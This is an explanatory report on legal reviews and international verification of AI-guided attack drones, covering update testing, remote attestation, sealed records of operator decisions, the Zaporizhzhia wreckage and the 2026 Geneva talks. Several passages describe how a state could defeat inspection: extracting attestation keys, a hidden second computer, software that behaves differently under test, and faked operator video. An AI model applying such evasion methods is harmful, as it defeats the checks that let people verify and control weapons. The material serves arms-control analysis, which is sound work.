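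According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the final day's meeting in Geneva that each state conducts these reviews under its own obligations. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. A country that buys a foreign weapon and needs the code or data for its own review must therefore secure access in the purchase contract.

An approved weapon rarely stays the same for long. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) examines how to conduct legal reviews when battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. The December draft would reopen the review only for significant modifications, though these include changes to a weapon's anticipated effects.

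Developers may not know whether an update has a significant impact until they test it. A practical rule is to repeat the recognition tests after every update to the weights and consult the lawyer if the results fall outside the limits set in the first review.

Each update has to be compared with the version the lawyer approved, because small changes compound. If each of ten updates raises the rate of wrong strikes by a tenth, no single update looks significant, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6.

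| Change | Tests to repeat | Does it reopen the legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| New battery of the same weight and power | Power supply, including to the monitor | No |
| New weights file | Recognition tests and borderline pictures | If results leave the limits of the first review |
| Lower threshold for accepting a target | Recognition tests | Yes, because the weapon will accept more objects |
| New camera | Recognition and tracking tests | If results leave the limits of the first review |
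| New target type | Recognition tests for that type | Yes |
| Larger warhead | Tests of blast and fragments, and new area margins | Yes |
| Same weapon in a new region | Recognition tests in similar terrain | Yes, if the first review assumed other conditions |

The December wording covers only changes to the weapon, so it excludes the last row. A drone that a lawyer approved for the steppe in winter may behave quite differently in a Mediterranean port in summer, even with the same software.

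### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

- Each claim in writing, with the failure, the unit, the maximum rate, the conditions and the confidence level.
- For every formal proof, the files that let another engineer rerun the checking program, and a list of assumptions with a measurement for each.
- The exact versions of the software and weights in every proof and test, with evidence that the delivered weapons carry the same ones.
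- Pass criteria with a date before the start of testing, and results from all series of tests, including failed and abandoned ones.
- The number of independent tests and failures for each kind of terrain and weather, without averaging them together.
- Results of repeated runs in which testers removed the target and left only a lookalike.
- The rate of needless aborts.
- A report by a team that tried to deceive the weapon and does not work for its developer, including how much time and access the team had.
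- A comparison of simulated and real attacks that lists the real failures the simulation missed.
- The conditions of use in the legal review, and a named person who decides whether a change reopens it.
- A plan for recording what the weapon hits in service, so that the buyer can compare the rate in combat with the rate in the tests.

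## Verifying the bounds on another state's weapons

A buyer can write tests, software versions and access to records into a contract, and refuse to pay if the developer doesn't deliver them, but a state has no such contract with its rival. If two neighbouring states agree that their attack drones will strike only targets a person has selected, each needs to check that the other is keeping the agreement, though both have good reasons to hide how their own drones work.

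In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. In *AI Verification* (2021), a paper for the Washington research centre CSET, Mittelsteadt points out that programmers use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected. A proof that a monitor keeps a drone inside its permitted area is verification in the programmers' sense, but a foreign government also has to know that the drone carries that monitor.

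### The same drone with different software

The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles required inspectors to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which was banned, from the SS-25, which was allowed but looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts solved this problem with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Any trained specialist could check the reading. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because researchers can't yet look inside a neural network and produce findings that all experts would accept.

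*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains why drones are difficult to inspect. The same aircraft can attack under remote control or by itself, and only the control software differs. Armies would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive, and even if they allowed one, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings, but around 40 countries already own such drones and won't give them up soon.

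Weapons that follow a human-selected target are even harder to verify. A drone that locks onto a truck marked by a human and a drone that searches for trucks itself both need a camera, a computer and recognition software. The difference may be one setting, such as whether the drone looks for another truck after it loses the first.

Altmann notes that an American government commission on AI concluded that arms control for such weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are more hopeful. They think states could ban some military uses of AI if everyone knew exactly which uses were banned, and that several methods of verification might work, although software makes all of them difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report, identifies workable ways to check AI in data centres but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules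 for mobile devices such as weapons. This is probably right, because data centres stay in one place and use a lot of electricity, while drones can be small enough to move by van.

### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt proposes protecting states' secrets by opening only part of a weapon to inspectors. States would agree on "verification zones", such as the subsystem that releases a bomb, and let inspectors read the code there. Everything else would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that it contained AI. A small program called a checkpoint would control which commands pass from the closed parts to the open ones. It might let navigation software send coordinates but block any command to fire. Inspectors would then trace the command to fire back to its source. If it could come from a closed part, they could not rule out that software had given it.

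This suits an aircraft that drops bombs. A drone that flies into its target has no separate release. It attacks by steering, and the steering software is what its owner most wants to hide. But the fuze is separate from the steering, so if the warhead can arm only with permission from a runtime monitor, a state could open the monitor and the fuze to inspection and keep the guidance software closed. Inspectors could then confirm the limits that a simple monitor enforces, such as area, time and number of strikes, but not whether the drone keeps tracking the same truck.

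Mittelsteadt accepts that engineers don't build current weapons this way and would have to introduce the zones gradually in new designs.

A less intrusive inspection would look only for AI chips. Mittelsteadt cited a forecast from around 2020 that 70 percent of the chips in AI systems would be specialised within five years, which would make them easy to recognise. But the drones in Zaporizhzhia carried a small Nvidia computer that students and start-ups also buy. That computer is just as useful for following a truck that an operator has marked, so finding one doesn't show that the drone chooses its own targets. Finding no AI chip is stronger evidence that it doesn't, although Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone.

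### Proving which software is running

Inspectors can also use the hashes that protect signed mission data to check whether a weapon's program has changed. An inspector who has examined the program can keep its hash and compare it with the hash of the program in the weapon a year later. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting weapons with a device that calculates the hash from time to time and broadcasts it to an observer.

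Ordinary computers already do something similar, called remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a security chip that never releases it.
2. When the computer starts, the chip records the hash of each program before the program runs.
3. The inspector sends a random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the number together with the hashes, and the inspector compares them with the hashes of the approved version.

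A signed answer from a weapon's security chip proves that a chip holding the signing key reported the approved software. The owner of an office computer usually has no reason to attack the computer's security chip, but a state that wants to cheat does. It also has laboratories and plenty of time. It could extract the key and produce false answers, or leave the approved computer in place to answer inspectors and use a second, hidden computer to steer the weapon. Requiring regular answers would make later software changes harder to hide, but no army would let its drones broadcast during an attack, because the signal would reveal them.

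Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that picks up the faint radiation a computer gives off when it runs a program. A change in its pattern could reveal altered code, and perhaps a second computer, but nobody yet knows whether this would work well enough on a weapon.

A matching hash is also useless unless somebody has established what that version does. For recognition software, this means testing its learned weights, which states guard closely. *Verification for International AI Governance* discusses a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing private data. In principle, two states could test a weapon there. One would supply the weights and the other pictures of lorries and ambulances, and the centre would release only the error rate. But a rival who can submit enough pictures will learn from the error rates what fools the software, so a neutral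 body would have to choose the pictures.

### Demonstrations and legal reviews

States can also watch each other's weapons operate. Altmann wants states to be obliged to accept observers at exercises and inspections of bases, as European states already do for conventional forces under the Vienna Document. Observers could ask for a run in which a similar truck replaces the one marked as the target. A strike on the substitute would show that the bound had failed, while an abort would show only that this drone, with the software it had that day, aborted in that run.

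The host state may have set up the drone to pass the inspection. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and reduce emissions only during the test. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A drone could similarly keep its hunting mode locked until somebody enters a wartime code.

Inspectors can make cheating harder by picking drones at random from a depot. If one drone in ten carries forbidden software, a random choice of 22 will include at least one about 90 percent of the time. This works only if the host doesn't have time to replace the software first. A crew that needs five minutes per drone can replace the software on 288 drones in a day, so 24 hours' notice would make the inspection nearly worthless.

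Exchanging legal reviews would take much less effort than inspecting the weapons themselves. A review can't prove that a stored weapon matches the one the lawyers examined, and a state can leave out unfavorable parts. But sharing a review commits the state to what it says about the weapon. For example, a government that has told others its drones abort after two seconds without a lock will have to explain a strike that came after ten seconds without one.

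### Sealed records of human decisions

Few people have worked out a complete scheme for verifying such weapons. iPRAW's four-page *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by an international panel of researchers, describes problems and possible solutions but doesn't propose a scheme. In the most detailed proposal, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann suggested checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it, because they considered it virtually impossible to prove in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode.

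Under their scheme, the operator's console records the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands and the commands. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander are, perhaps by requiring each to insert a physical key. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", so called because everyone knows its design, stores only the record's hash and the time. The console sends the hash and time to the weapon, where a second glass box stores them along with the time of firing.

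Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes at intervals. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation can ask for the record of a particular strike and check that it produces the same hash. An enemy who stole the hashes would learn nothing about the attacks.

The scheme's main strength is that the state has to commit to a record at the moment of the strike, before it knows whether anyone will complain, and can't write a better one afterwards. The organisation can also request the records of strikes chosen at random. If the records of 5 percent of strikes show no real human decision, 60 random requests have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Altmann lists grounds for suspicion that would justify a request, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could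 plausibly control.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. That is plausible for a large drone flown from a control station, but less so for a soldier in a trench with goggles and a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

A drone that explodes on impact destroys its glass box. In Altmann's version, such a drone sends its data to the control station before the attack, and the station stores both hashes. Altmann says the rules for these weapons still have to be devised, and jamming makes that a serious gap.

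### One disputed strike

Suppose a drone hits a white delivery van on a village road and kills the driver. The driver's government says the drone chose the van by itself. The attacker says an operator had selected an army lorry.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:16:50 | An army lorry appears on the operator's screen | Sealed record |
| 14:17:02 | The operator confirms the lorry as the target | Sealed record |
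| 14:17:04 | The record closes, and the drone acknowledges its hash | Glass box on the console |
| 14:17:08 | Jamming cuts the link | The attacker's ordinary video, which has no seal |
| 14:17:31 | The drone hits the van | A resident's phone video and the wreckage |

Eight months later, the organisation asks for the record, and the hash matches. The record shows that somebody with the operator's key looked at a picture of a lorry for 12 seconds and confirmed it 29 seconds before the strike. It also shows that the console was in contact with the drone. This is good evidence against the claim that no person selected anything.

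The record doesn't show why the drone hit the van. The drone may have lost the lorry behind a house and followed the van by mistake, or its software may have been free to attack any vehicle, regardless of the operator's choice. Both explanations fit the record because it ended 27 seconds before impact. The scheme can therefore verify that a person selected a target, but not that the weapon kept to it.

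Evidence from many strikes would reveal more than evidence from a single strike. If the wreckage showed that a state's drones often hit something other than the object in the record, the state would have to admit to either a poor tracker or a hidden mode. Footage of the attack from a second drone could settle individual cases if it also went into the sealed record.

The attacker might also produce no record and say that the glass box had failed, which would be believable if it happened once. Each new hash could include the one before it to make missing records easier to detect, since removing a record from the middle of the series would break the chain.

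Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim only to make the evidence hard to forge. Forgery has become easier since 2013, because software can now generate convincing video of a person's hands on controls. The state owns the console and the cameras, so it could feed the glass box an invented scene. But it would have to invent a scene within seconds for every unsupervised strike, and each scene would have to match the weather, the satellite pictures and the wreckage. These requirements are still a considerable obstacle to faking a thousand strikes, but they offer much less protection against one carefully prepared fake.

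A genuine confirmation may also involve very little scrutiny of the target. An operator who approves 200 targets in an hour spends at most 18 seconds on each, on average. The records would at least show that pace.

### What investigators read in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage

Investigators can sometimes examine a weapon without its owner's consent. After the strike beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, Ukrainian specialists opened the small computers from the wreckage and from test drones that had come down intact. None of the computers was encrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The specialists could therefore see the terrain pictures the drones navigated by, and code specifying which classes of object the software had learned to attack. Ukrainian experts said in an account published by BlackSeaNews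 that these classes included petrol stations.

If the specialists are right about the code, it is far better evidence of a hunting mode than a missing antenna or an Nvidia chip. No inspection scheme that states have seriously discussed would give a foreign government as much evidence. The pictures show where the operators sent the drones, and the classes show what the software could look for when the drones arrived. Neither shows how well the software recognised those things. If the specialists also recovered the weights, they could run the software on new pictures and find out, for example, whether it classifies a water tank as a propane tank.

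They learned less about the bounds from the hardware, but they did learn something about supply. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same kind of module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Insider reports that it was made in March 2025, after Western countries restricted exports to Russia. Nvidia said it doesn't sell the modules in Russia but can't track what resellers do with them. Export controls are therefore an unreliable way to keep such weapons bounded.

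These claims still depend on the word of one side in the war, because a reporter's photograph of a module doesn't show what is stored on it. Ukraine could strengthen the evidence in the next case by letting neutral specialists copy the module's memory and publish a hash of it before anyone else works on the module.

Future cases may not be as clear as this one. Nvidia's software for these modules supports encrypted storage, so Russia could easily protect the data on future drones, and the publicity has given it a reason to. Investigators would still find the camera and the computer, and could still note the missing antenna and the radio silence, but they could not read the maps or the list of targets. If they recovered an intact drone, they might be able to switch it on, show pictures to its camera and watch which way it tries to steer, unless its designers had prevented it from restarting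 after a crash.

Armies have a legitimate reason to encrypt a weapon's software, because an enemy who knows how a drone identifies targets can build decoys. But encryption is a separate choice from the signatures that protect a target record, since signing prevents changes without hiding anything. A state that wanted others to check its weapons could sign the software and leave it readable, or encrypt it and give a neutral body the decryption key.

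### Türkiye's statement on source code

Shortly before the Geneva group adopted its report in September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that the text does not oblige anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones, so it has both commercial and military secrets to protect. The military concern is reasonable, because an enemy with the training images could see which vehicles and kinds of camouflage the software has learned and look for the ones that are missing.

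Gubrud and Altmann's scheme avoids the problem because the organisation receives hashes and, much later, records of particular strikes, and needs neither source code nor training data. Mittelsteadt's zones would expose some code, but only small parts that a state could design to contain no secrets. Türkiye's statement doesn't rule out either proposal, because it concerns what the report requires, and states can agree to more.

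These replies don't help with recognition. Whether a drone can tell the selected truck from the one behind it depends on the weights, and outsiders can learn about those only by examining or testing them. An essay in War on the Rocks about agreements on advanced AI describes the same dilemma, in which providing more assurance may expose something valuable and limiting that exposure leaves some doubt.

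Sealed records also contain secrets, such as how good the camera is and how the operators choose their targets. Altmann relies on a delay of some months, probably not much more than a year, to make these secrets harmless. In a war as long as the one in Ukraine, year-old video could still be useful to the enemy.

### Keeping bounds that an enemy has dropped

Mittelsteadt quotes a demanding standard set by Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. Sealed records cannot meet this standard in a short war, because a six-week campaign would be over before anyone opened them. Mittelsteadt replies that even an uncertain chance of discovery discourages some cheating. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at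 people and lesser military targets, but expected that stronger ones might be necessary where the strategic balance was at stake.

They saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous modes for weapons they had declared to be under human control. But they argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need development and testing on a scale that would be difficult to hide. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* adds that national intelligence should reveal any banned activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument. Russia has tested autonomous drones in attacks on a city, and Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to a former Ukrainian defence minister cited by Meduza. No treaty forbids these tests, and once a war has produced working software, a state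 can store it on a disk and load it onto thousands of bounded drones within days.

Altmann fears that even honest states will keep a forbidden version in reserve if they suspect that others are doing so. In a discouraging precedent, the main naval powers agreed in the 1930s that submarines would not sink merchant ships without first bringing the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to attack. Germany soon abandoned the rule in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

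Other limits have lasted without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets, on blinding lasers and on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. Armies gave up little by accepting these bans, since other weapons did the same job. A drone that can find a new target despite jamming is worth much more to them than the banned weapons were.

How long a state keeps a bound in wartime will probably depend on how much the bound reduces hits. If a check cuts correct hits from 95 to 85.5 per 100 drones, the state can make up for it by building only 11 percent more drones. But if a ban on picking a new target after losing the first one halves the hits on moving vehicles, the side that keeps the ban needs twice as many drones for the same result, and its commanders will be under much greater pressure to drop it.

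Some bounds also protect the army that uses them. A commander has strong reason to exclude friendly positions from the permitted area whatever the enemy does, so limits on place and time are the most likely to last. Armies are more likely to drop the rule that a person must select each target, because it hampers them most when jamming is heavy and the law of war does not clearly require it. The duty to spare civilians still applies when the enemy ignores it, but an army could decide that its drones can meet that duty without a human choosing the target.

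### The September report and the November conference

The Geneva report contains almost nothing on verification. When In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting in September, the agreed elements included a definition, the law that applies, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risks, and responsibility. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch's summary included no inspections, exchange of data or organisation to check compliance. Legal reviews come closest to verification, but each state conducts its own. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme, reported that participants in an online consultation in January had complained that the draft only recommended reviews, testing and training, which they thought should be obligatory.

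Austria told the September meeting that the result was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the report to become the basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and asked for further discussions.

The decision was up to the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, who followed the talks. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. At about two in the morning on the last day, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected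 to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The group of experts will continue its work in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that it will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

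A process in which Russia and the United States each have a veto is very unlikely to produce intrusive inspections, but smaller steps don't need everyone's agreement. Fujimoto and Benz point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, in which states reduced risks by telling each other more, without agreeing to limits. Altmann suggests that states could start sealing their records before any treaty exists and leave the hashes with an intermediary they trust. A government whose drone had hit a van could then release the record and let the intermediary confirm that nobody had changed it since the strike.
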